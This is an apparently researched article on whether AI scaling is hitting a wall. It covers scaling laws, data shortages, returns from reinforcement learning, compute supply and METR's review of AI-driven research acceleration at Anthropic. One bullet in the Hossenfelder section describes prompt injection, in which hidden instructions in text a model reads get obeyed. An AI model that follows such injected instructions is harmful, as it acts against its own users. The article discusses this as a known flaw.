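The first step is standard physics, and the second is nearly right. For example, beta decay, a form of radioactivity, involves energies of around a million electronvolts, while the particle responsible, the W boson, has a mass equivalent to about 80 billion electronvolts. The older theory of beta decay leaves this particle out, and the resulting error is roughly the square of the ratio between the two energies, or about 1.6 parts in ten billion. Almost any experiment at the coarser level would miss that. But physicists estimated the W boson's mass before anyone had produced one, by combining measurements at lower energies with a good theory. The finer level has small effects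 on the coarser one, so inferring it is extremely hard but not always impossible.

The third step is much weaker. A photograph of a hand contains no usable information about quarks, but a physics textbook does. Libraries and the web hold the results of centuries of measurement with microscopes, telescopes and particle colliders. A model trained on them starts with those results, which Aristotle did not have. If the argument works, the limit lies near the edge of what people have measured and written down, far beyond everyday experience. Human physicists face the same limit until they run a new experiment.

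Decoupling also helps a model that only has to work at the coarse level. If each scale can be understood largely without the ones below it, an accountant doesn't need particle physics, and neither does an AI system doing the accounts. Most paid work is like this. Hossenfelder's argument is therefore much stronger against the hope that a language model will discover new fundamental physics by reading than against the hope that it will become a much better programmer. Insiders reportedly found Orion disappointing at coding, but a hidden physical level can hardly be the reason, since people invented programming languages and wrote down their rules.

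#### Induction, and what it can recover

A common reply is that Hossenfelder describes a failure of deduction, while neural networks learn by induction. Training searches for the structure that best predicts the data rather than deducing the hidden level from it, much as scientists guess at a mechanism and keep the guess that fits. The reply is correct but incomplete, because induction needs evidence that distinguishes between possibilities. If two theories of the finer level predict exactly the same text, no amount of that text will show which is true, and the learner can only prefer the simpler one.

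Even when the data are enough to determine the answer, a model may not find it. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes a test of whether predictive models recover the system that generated their data. One system was the board game Othello, in which players place black and white disks on a grid. The models predicted the legal moves accurately but did badly at working out the full board, including disks that did not affect the next move. Across the cases tested, the models did worse as the systems became more complex.

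This failure has a different cause from the limit Hossenfelder describes, though it may seem to support her argument. A list of the moves played so far determines the whole Othello board, so the models had the information but failed to extract it. Better training could fix that. Her argument is about information missing from the data, which no training method could supply.

*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, raises a more serious difficulty for the reply from induction. It distinguishes induction, which finds rules in accumulated cases, from abduction, which invents a cause or a new rule to explain a surprising result. Zahavy's main example is Einstein's theory of gravity. Models learn by adjusting to the error in their predictions, but Newton's theory already fitted the observations extremely well, so there was very little error to learn from. The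 Decoder reports that Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive Einstein's theory if someone supplied the theory's starting assumptions. In his view, the bottleneck is coming up with those assumptions.

That is a limit on one type of reasoning, and Zahavy hopes that models able to simulate the physical world could overcome it. The limit would also leave models a lot of room to improve, because very few tasks require replacing a well-confirmed theory.

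#### New data, and no date

Developers can also give models data that no existing text contains. A model can learn from experiments by directing laboratory equipment and receiving the measurements or, on a tiny scale, by writing a program, running it and reading the error message. Hossenfelder's own example allows for this, since Aristotle lacked a collider. Her conclusion therefore covers only what a model can learn from a given body of data. It would be a hard wall for compute and for more data of the same kind, but not for other inputs.

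The argument also doesn't show when models will reach the wall. Every step was as true in 2019, before GPT-3, as it was in November 2024, and none contains a quantity that someone could compare with a model's size or score. At most, the argument shows that a limit exists. Hossenfelder's claim that models had reached it relied on the press reports, which described smaller gains than the labs had hoped for. In *The wall confronting large language models*, the physicists Coveney and Succi (2025) argue instead from the scaling laws that models can hardly reduce the uncertainty of their predictions.

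### What Hossenfelder has said since

Her later statements are more mixed than the title of that video suggests. Three months after it, in February 2025, she reviewed several new models and results in a video called "AI Rapidly Gets Smarter, And Makes Some of Us Dumber". That July she told Hunter (2025), in *Sabine Hossenfelder on AI, bad physics, and why science needs reform*, that AI tools were good at quickly reading and synthesizing a large literature. One had correctly explained to her why a confusing claim in a decades-old paper was wrong. But she did not think the tools were truly creative.

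Later in 2025 she made a stronger claim, that current AI has three problems which she considers fundamentally unsolvable. According to Video Highlight's *Current AI Models have 3 Unfixable Problems*, a summary of that video, she starts from the complaint that today's models are built to find patterns in particular kinds of data and can't reason abstractly. She then discusses three faults:

- **Hallucination.** Models give false answers when the right one is rare or absent in their training data. She grants that rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty could reduce the harm, though users may not like hearing "I don't know".
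- **Prompt injection.** An attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and the model obeys them because it can't reliably tell its user's commands from other text. She expects stricter formats to help without solving the problem.
- **Weak extrapolation.** Models do well between the examples they have seen and badly outside them. Her evidence includes failed attempts to generate a video of Jupiter using a vacuum cleaner.

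She concludes that human-level machine intelligence will need a new kind of system, but that current models may still improve at specific tasks such as translation.

This thesis differs from the one about scales, and only the last fault implies a limit on capability. A model could become far better at mathematics while remaining open to prompt injection. Failures at odd videos are weak evidence of a permanent limit, because the next generation of models may succeed at them.

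Her doubts about programming were easier to check. TwinMind's *I Didn't Believe that AI is the Future of Coding* summarizes a video in which she mocks companies for answering every disappointment with a bigger model, which reminds her of particle physics. She also says that feeding code to a language model is like handing recipes to a fast-food chain, and that the results are mediocre. Of all her doubts, these have held up the worst, because coding has since turned out to be one of the two areas where reinforcement learning has helped most.

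By April 2026 she was worried about what AI could do in her own field. In her newsletter issue *The Speed of Dark, Trouble for MOND, Physicists' AI Problem*, she wrote that AI systems were almost good enough to mass-produce papers that would merit publication in the foundations of physics. She meant this mainly as an insult to the field, where she considers most published work worthless. Her remark is compatible with the argument about scales, which concerns real discoveries, but it puts AI close to the working standard of a research profession. Nine months earlier, she had told Hunter that anyone wanting more nonsense could already use GPT.

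### Hooker: smaller models are catching up

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, draws on the record of actual models in her essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling." She argues that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing fast. Dubach argues in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that the race for compute had pushed universities out of AI research, but that as returns to scale diminish, the valuable skills become those for improving algorithms, data and designs, none of which needs a billion-dollar budget.

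Hooker's most striking evidence is that small new models beat large old ones. For example, she reports that Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024 with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, an Abu Dhabi model released about seven months earlier with 180 billion.

The contrast between Falcon and Llama is smaller when training data are counted. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens and the Falcon team 3.5 trillion. Falcon had more than twenty times as many parameters as Llama, but by the rule of 6 × N × D operations it took only about five times as much compute. The corrected scaling formula still predicts a lower loss for Falcon, 1.93 against 2.02 for Llama. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained on different text, but the formula clearly can't account for Llama's success. Cleaner data and better training methods probably can, which supports Hooker's view that developers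 can improve a model without making it bigger.

Her example doesn't show that making models bigger has stopped working. Testing that requires comparing models of different sizes that the same team built in the same way at the same time. Meta released a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters alongside the small one, and it scored 82% on the MMLU exam, compared with 68% for the small one. Small models were catching up with the large models of earlier years but remained well behind the large models of the same year.

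### Sutskever: something is missing, but progress won't stall

At a research conference in December 2024, Sutskever explained the remark he had made to Reuters. He said pretraining in its familiar form would end because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel. His claim was that one input, data, was running short, and he expected agents, synthetic data and inference compute to take over.

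He went further in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was now returning to an age of research, though with very large computers. (He had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, so these periods are loose.) He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He thought the basic flaw was that models generalize far worse than people do.

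Many listeners took this as a declaration that scaling was over. A few days later, Sutskever corrected them on X, writing that scaling current methods would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. Marcus lists him among the experts who have voiced concerns of their own, and both think today's methods lack something essential. But Sutskever's view is weak support for the claim that scaling has hit a wall, because he expects those methods to keep improving.

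### Which forecasts could have turned out wrong?

Most of these claims have no date or threshold, so no result could count against them. The table lists the more specific ones, along with Hossenfelder's two main claims for comparison. It includes Bill Gates's forecast because Hossenfelder cited it in her video. Two entries refer to ten tasks that Marcus drew up in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, as the basis for a bet. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

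| Forecast | Made in | What would refute it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates: GPT-5 will not be much better than GPT-4 | 2023 | A much better GPT-5 | Wrong |
| Hossenfelder: models trained on text and images will reach a limit | 2024 | Nothing, without a level or a date | Untestable |
| Marcus: no system will solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 | 2024–25 | Five solved tasks | Correct, by his own count |
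| Marcus, in the bet: no more than seven of the ten tasks solved by the end of 2027 | 2024 | Eight solved tasks | Open |
| Hossenfelder: the three problems are unfixable | 2025 | A model of the current type without one of them | Open, with no agreed threshold |
| Marcus: no artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2026 or 2027 | 2025 | AGI, by an agreed definition | Open |
| Sutskever: scaling current methods will not stall | 2025 | A plateau despite growing compute | Open |

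Gates's forecast was clearly wrong as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150, while even GPT-4o, a later and better model than the original GPT-4, scores 127. At 5 points per doubling of METR's time horizon, that 23-point gap corresponds to between four and five doublings. Gates could fairly reply that he meant larger models, and that much of the gain came from training models to reason.

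Marcus says that sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. He deserves credit for writing them down in advance, which few people on either side do. But a prediction that something dramatic won't happen within a year is usually safe, and it can come true just as easily whether AI has hit a wall or is progressing steadily. His predictions for 2026 have the same weakness, because none of them concerns how much a model gains from additional compute. He predicted that AGI would not arrive, that home robots would remain mostly demonstrations, that work on alternatives to language models would increase, that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of a financial bubble, and that AI would become an issue in the American midterm elections.

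In the same post he kept to his thesis. Many people would now agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns, he wrote, and faith in it as a route to AGI had dissipated. That was a fair description of the mood in late 2025, but it did not last. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and follows AI closely, many experts suddenly began to predict in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was imminent. It argues that while opinion swung, AI had become a bit more useful every month for years.

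## What could make scaling stop working?

Four other proposed mechanisms are quantitative, unlike Hossenfelder's argument from scales. They are very small scaling exponents, a shortage of human text, poor returns from reinforcement learning, and limits on how fast companies can add computing capacity. Their numbers can be used to estimate how much each would slow progress and whether any could stop it.

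### Small exponents

Coveney and Succi compare language models with ordinary scientific computing. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by averaging random samples, have an error proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as much computing, which scientists already consider a lot. In general, if error falls as 1/resources^α, cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times the resources. For language models, Coveney and Succi use an exponent of 0.1, which they call generous, and get a factor of ten billion. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for compute, the factor is 10^20.

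Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the largest AI data center known in mid-2026 at $35 billion. Ten billion of those would cost about three million times the world's yearly economic output, and that estimate assumes the generous exponent.

A tenfold cut in errors matters a great deal in science because the risk of error compounds over long chains of work. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, a 100-step calculation succeeds only 37% of the time. Cutting that chance to 0.1% raises the success rate to 90%.

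Coveney and Succi also suggest why the exponents are so small. A neural network can turn random inputs that follow a bell curve into outputs where extreme values are much more common. They think networks can learn largely because of this, but averages of such outputs settle very slowly, so the uncertainty persists. They add that chance correlations come to outnumber real ones as a dataset grows. This explanation is tentative, and they do not derive the value 0.1 from it.

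Coveney and Succi describe scaling as "wall-free, for now" because the scaling exponents for language models are still positive. By a wall they mean a point where extra resources make results worse. Their example is a computer estimating the slope of a curve from two nearby points. Moving the points closer together improves the estimate at first, but eventually rounding errors outweigh the gain and the estimate gets worse. They consider the debate about a wall fairly unimportant, because they think the returns from scaling are already too small to be sustainable.

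#### Is loss the right measure of error?

This argument is weak because it treats loss as the rate of mistakes. In the corrected formula, the irreducible floor makes up 1.82 of the trillion-parameter model's loss of 1.88, so the total cannot be cut tenfold, to 0.19. A cut that large is also unnecessary, because a model can be perfectly reliable about chemistry without knowing whether a chemist will write "large" or "big". Coveney and Succi concede that loss is only a "pseudo-metric" of quality, but their calculation depends on it.

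If the calculation covers only the part of the loss above the floor, a tenfold cut takes about 400,000 times as much compute, rather than 10^20 times, because with the corrected constants that part falls roughly as compute to the power −0.18. At today's prices, this would still cost more than a century of world output. But if the combined twelvefold yearly gain from compute and algorithms that Forethought cites could continue, a factor of 400,000 would take a little over five years, and a factor of 10^20 nearly nineteen.

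Errors on actual tasks don't follow the loss closely either, as Chinchilla's clear lead over Gopher on MMLU showed.

Developers can also make a system more reliable without making the model more accurate. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and a program can recognize a correct answer. Allowing up to three attempts then reduces the failure rate to 0.1%, using at most three times the compute. In practice, attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, and many scientific questions have no such checker, so the gain is usually smaller. Still, Coveney and Succi recommend systems in which a model proposes steps and other components evaluate them. They leave reasoning models out of their analysis, although they doubt that agents built from language models will scale much better.

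Their best example of pretraining alone becoming poor value for money is GPT-4.5, which cost users 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o but was not substantially better at mathematics or science. But even with a small exponent, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion, so there is neither a hard wall nor a plateau. Progress slows only if developers multiply their compute more slowly than before.

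### Running out of text

A run with 400,000 times today's compute would also need more text than people have written. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If a developer spent all of that on pretraining, at 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 41 trillion tokens. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the data needed grows with the square root of compute, so the larger run would need about 26,000 trillion tokens.

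Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure discounts low-quality text and includes the benefit of training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use up the stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the text a run needs grows by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times a year. Starting from 41 trillion tokens in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, it reaches 300 trillion around the end of 2027. Developers who train smaller models for longer, with 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, would get there around the start of 2027.

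#### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much repetition helps by training about 400 models with different amounts of it. They fitted the formula

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of times the model repeats them after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and it came out at about 15.4. Four passes through a text are therefore worth 3.7 times as much as one, compared with 4 times if all the text were fresh. Ten passes are worth 7.8 times as much as one, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16.4 times as much.

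Repeating data can postpone the shortage but not prevent it. Villalobos and colleagues already include a few passes over the data in their estimate of 300 trillion tokens. Going from four passes to the maximum would multiply the effective supply by another 4.4, but demand grows by more than that in two years.

#### Text written by models

Synthetic text has no such limit on quantity, but its quality depends on how developers make and select it. If a model trains only on another model's output, its training data contains too few rare facts and unusual phrasings, because the other model seldom produced them. Its own output then contains even fewer. After several generations of models trained this way, the rare cases disappear, which is called model collapse. Coveney and Succi have a similar fear, that errors will compound as models learn from synthetic data.

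That result depends on discarding the human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared training in which each generation's synthetic data replaces the old data with training in which it is added to the old data. In a simple linear model with an exact solution, replacing the data made the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while keeping the old data held the error below about 1.6 times its first value. Experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

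A model can avoid collapse and still learn nothing new from synthetic text. For it to learn something new, training needs a way to separate good synthetic text from bad, such as a program that runs code or checks a proof. Synthetic data is therefore most likely to replace human text in programming and mathematics, and least likely to do so in history or law.

#### What would a shortage look like?

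If the supply stuck at 300 trillion tokens, the corrected formula would still leave a data penalty of about 0.011, so even an infinitely large model could not get its loss below 1.828. That would be a hard wall for model size and pretraining compute on that kind of text. But it is close to the floor of 1.817, and more than four-fifths of the trillion-parameter model's remaining reducible loss lies above it. Developers would see gains shrink gradually over many increases in size rather than stop suddenly. These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, so they are better evidence about the shape of the limit than about its exact position.

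The newest evidence shows no such flattening yet. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, at the start of the period when Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out. But OpenAI measured this loss on its own code, and developers can generate and check new code for training relatively easily. This is therefore weak evidence of how well models are still learning from ordinary prose.

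### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seemed like a way around the shortage of human text because it needs problems with checkable answers rather than more text. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued that the returns from reinforcement learning were surprisingly poor.

Ord compared the two charts OpenAI published with o1, each covering roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Accuracy on the mathematics contest rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the reinforcement learning compute. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. In a later OpenAI chart that included o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which fits this estimate.

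Ord then compared this with pretraining, using published estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching the improvement between successive GPT generations would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

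Developers nevertheless made large gains from reinforcement learning at first with little extra compute, because they were starting from almost none. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero as on pretraining. Multiplying that amount by ten would raise the combined total by only about a third. The table shows how this advantage disappears as reinforcement learning grows.

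| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

xAI's chart from the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as its pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, after which developers would have to rely mainly on scaling inference.

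Ord's argument about the small starting point is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. The factor of a million is much less secure. It multiplies several rough estimates, and the slopes come from a few charts, mostly of one mathematics contest. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of these charts. Ord also assumed that pretraining growth had stalled, whereas OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 suggest a pause. His estimate also holds the training method fixed, although developers keep changing it.

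#### A measured ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tested how much the method matters, in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train most AI models). They gave models mathematics problems with checkable answers and recorded the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The results followed a sigmoid:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the pass rate before it. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs, so B and C_mid together describe efficiency.

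For example, suppose the ceiling is 61%, which Khatri and colleagues found for their best method on a model with 8 billion parameters. Suppose also that the model starts at 20%, B is 2 and C_mid is 3,000 GPU-hours. The last column shows what another method with the same ceiling but a B of 1 would achieve.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate with B = 2 | Pass rate with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 30% |
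| 3,000 | 41% | 41% |
| 9,000 | 57% | 51% |
| 30,000 | 61% | 57% |
| 300,000 | 61% | 61% |

Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes nine times as much compute when B = 2 and 81 times as much when B = 1. A less efficient method can therefore look like it has a lower ceiling if the run stops at 9,000 hours. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones.

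A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points on the ceiling.

This is unusually direct evidence of a hard wall. For a given model, set of problems and training method, more reinforcement learning compute would never take the pass rate above a ceiling, A. But that ceiling changes if any of those three things does. In one setup, using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, though progress was slower at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling, and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A stall in pretraining would therefore limit what reinforcement learning could add.

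The value A is a pass rate on one collection of problems, so it can't exceed 100% even for a perfect mathematician. It isn't a limit on AI in general, because a model that approached it could move on to harder problems.

Estimating a ceiling also requires a long enough run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the sigmoid typically flattens only late, far beyond the reach of most training runs limited by compute. Before that, a formula with no ceiling, in which the pass rate rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute, fits about as well. Both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation on average. Their forecasts for twice as much compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. A developer can therefore predict the result of the next doubling quite accurately without knowing where the ceiling is or whether the run can reach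 it.

#### Paying for longer answers

By Ord's figures, inference compute has better returns, but customers pay for it on every answer. If an answer that is right 20% of the time costs one cent, making it right 80% of the time costs a dollar. All users of a better-trained model get the improvement for a single training bill, although a larger model also costs more to run.

That cost is high, but it falls quickly. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in inference would become as cheap as the original answer in between eight months and just over two years. Scores on some tests still level off as inference increases, sometimes below 80%, and longer reasoning can't supply a measurement that the model lacks.

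Reinforcement learning and inference both show diminishing returns, and each reinforcement learning setup has a performance ceiling. If developers ran out of ways to raise those ceilings, progress would plateau on tasks with checkable answers. The evidence so far favors a milder outcome, in which progress slows once reinforcement learning makes up most of the cost of training.

### Chips, power, money and construction time

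Scaling also depends on how much compute developers can get, not only on what they gain from it, and limits on supply are already visible. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The doubling time has therefore lengthened from between four and five months to about nine.

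The figures describe additions, so 2.5-fold growth means that companies installed 2.5 times as much new capacity in a quarter as in the same quarter a year earlier. Even if additions stopped growing, the total would keep rising. If additions had grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and then stayed constant, and nobody retired old chips, the total would still grow by 60% in the first year and by about 38% in the second.

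Growth fell from sixfold partly because 2023 was an exceptional year, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its newest generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

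Even if the world's supply of AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the largest training run can't continue its old trend of fivefold annual growth forever, because its share of that supply would double every year. Starting from 2%, the largest run would need the entire supply in less than six years. Developers also need chips for serving customers and for research, so training runs would have to grow more slowly well before then.

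Construction time hasn't prevented rapid growth so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold growth a year. The Colossus 1 site in Memphis went from the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips to 200,000 in about five months. But construction time does delay the effects of a change in investment. Companies ordered much of this year's capacity at least a year ago, so a cut in spending today would mostly affect later models.

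Power and money become tighter limits as sites grow. The $35 billion data center has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, a site ten times larger would follow within two years. Without better or cheaper chips, it would cost $350 billion and need about 11 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that all the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, comparable to New York state. Newer chips do more work per watt and per dollar, so computing capacity can grow faster than power use or spending.

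Financing may be the first limit that scaling reaches. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding, so further growth would depend on what lenders and shareholders expect from AI. If models disappointed them, investment could fall quickly.

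None of this would be a hard wall, because another chip would still improve a model by as much as before. The usual result would be a slowdown, and its size would depend partly on how much algorithmic progress slowed with it. A financial crash could produce a temporary plateau.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If any of these limits were about to stop progress, a leading developer would probably notice before outsiders did. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

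METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team, but not all, held this view.

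The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, most of which fit about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. The size of the acceleration is therefore very uncertain, and part of it may reflect an unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025. But all of these estimates are above 1, so none shows a slowdown.

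The faster period began in the same month that Ord published his warning about reinforcement learning. His arithmetic could still be right, because better methods can raise the return on the same compute. But the timing shows that poor returns under a fixed method are a weak guide to overall progress a year ahead.

#### What is driving the acceleration?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree about AI's share. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated these answers as very loose evidence.

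A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. For example, doubling the pace of Forethought's twelvefold yearly gain means a 144-fold yearly gain. If compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to supply a factor of 36 each year instead of 3, which is about 3.3 times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times.

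Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery through labor alone requires nine times as much effective labor. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and estimates that it would take about 10 times as much effective labor, though this estimate is very uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's figure of 80%. He argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments, as distinct from compute for training a final model. In his formula, the pace of discovery is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Tripling the pace takes about 7.4 times as much effective labor if research compute stays the same, but only three times as much if research compute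 also triples. Counting this extra compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, but METR's finding about training compute does not rule out growth in research compute as a cause.

#### How far can outsiders rely on it?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the cuts protected information that could help its competitors move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Outsiders can therefore hardly check the finding that matters most to whether scaling has hit a wall. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

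The investigators worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models themselves. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed their work. METR disclosed all of this, which makes the assessment more credible but doesn't replace the missing data.

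The results also come from a single company and from tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning works best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), still sees them as a sign that AI might fully take over its own improvement within a year. That would require the acceleration to produce further acceleration, and Cotra's point about easy ideas is a reason to doubt it. As ideas get harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, unless the company adds people or compute faster. If Tadepalli is right about the role of experiments, that pace also depends on the supply of chips, which is already growing more slowly than before.

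## What does the record of frontier models show?

The best score on Epoch AI's index once rose by only 0.3 points in eleven and a half months, which is a plateau by almost any definition. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2 in Epoch's data of September 2026. The first model to beat it, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, came out at the end of February 2024 and scores 126.5.

### The year nobody beat GPT-4

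These scores weren't available at the time, because the method behind the index dates from 2025, but suppose an observer had had them in February 2024. Several well-funded companies had spent a year trying to pass GPT-4, and the one that succeeded had barely done so. The observer would probably have concluded that language models were leveling off at about GPT-4's ability. A straight line through the two records would have predicted a score of about 127 for the best model of November 2026, but the actual score was 174. Marcus's April 2024 claim of diminishing returns was a fair description of the previous year.

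In the six and a half months after Claude 3 Opus, the record rose ten points to 136.6, set by OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini. No model since GPT-4 has led for nearly as long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the second-longest lead, held by o1, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus took it, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

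Models below the record improved fast during the flat year, a sign that it might not last. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, seven points less than Claude 3 Opus. Meta's best open model scored 109.7 in February 2023, and its successor scored 122.6 in April 2024. GPT-4 had started far ahead, and its rivals spent the year catching up while OpenAI released a cheaper version, GPT-4 Turbo, with about the same score. The rivals' progress did not rule out a ceiling, since they would also have closed in on GPT-4 if no model could score much higher. But until a second company reached GPT-4's level, there was very little evidence either way.

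The plateau may also be partly due to measurement error. The 90% range for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scores only 121.9. If the original's true score was closer to 122, then scores rose slowly during the year that looks flat.

### The models taken as tests of pretraining

Frontier developers rarely release models that differ only in pretraining compute. Meta came closest in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose three sizes all trained on the same text. The model with 8 billion parameters scores 115.4, the 70-billion model 125.5 and the 405-billion model 129.0. Compute is proportional to parameters here, so the score rose about 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute from the small model to the medium one, but only 4.6 from medium to large.

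The corrected scaling formula predicts most of this apparent sharp drop in returns. By the formula, going from 70 to 405 billion parameters reduces the loss about 40% as much as going from 8 to 70 billion does. The measured score rose about a third as much. The uncertainty ranges of the two larger models overlap, so the difference between 40% and a third means little. Up to 405 billion parameters, the Llama models show no sign of a wall, and their diminishing returns are what developers could have expected in advance.

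#### GPT-4.5

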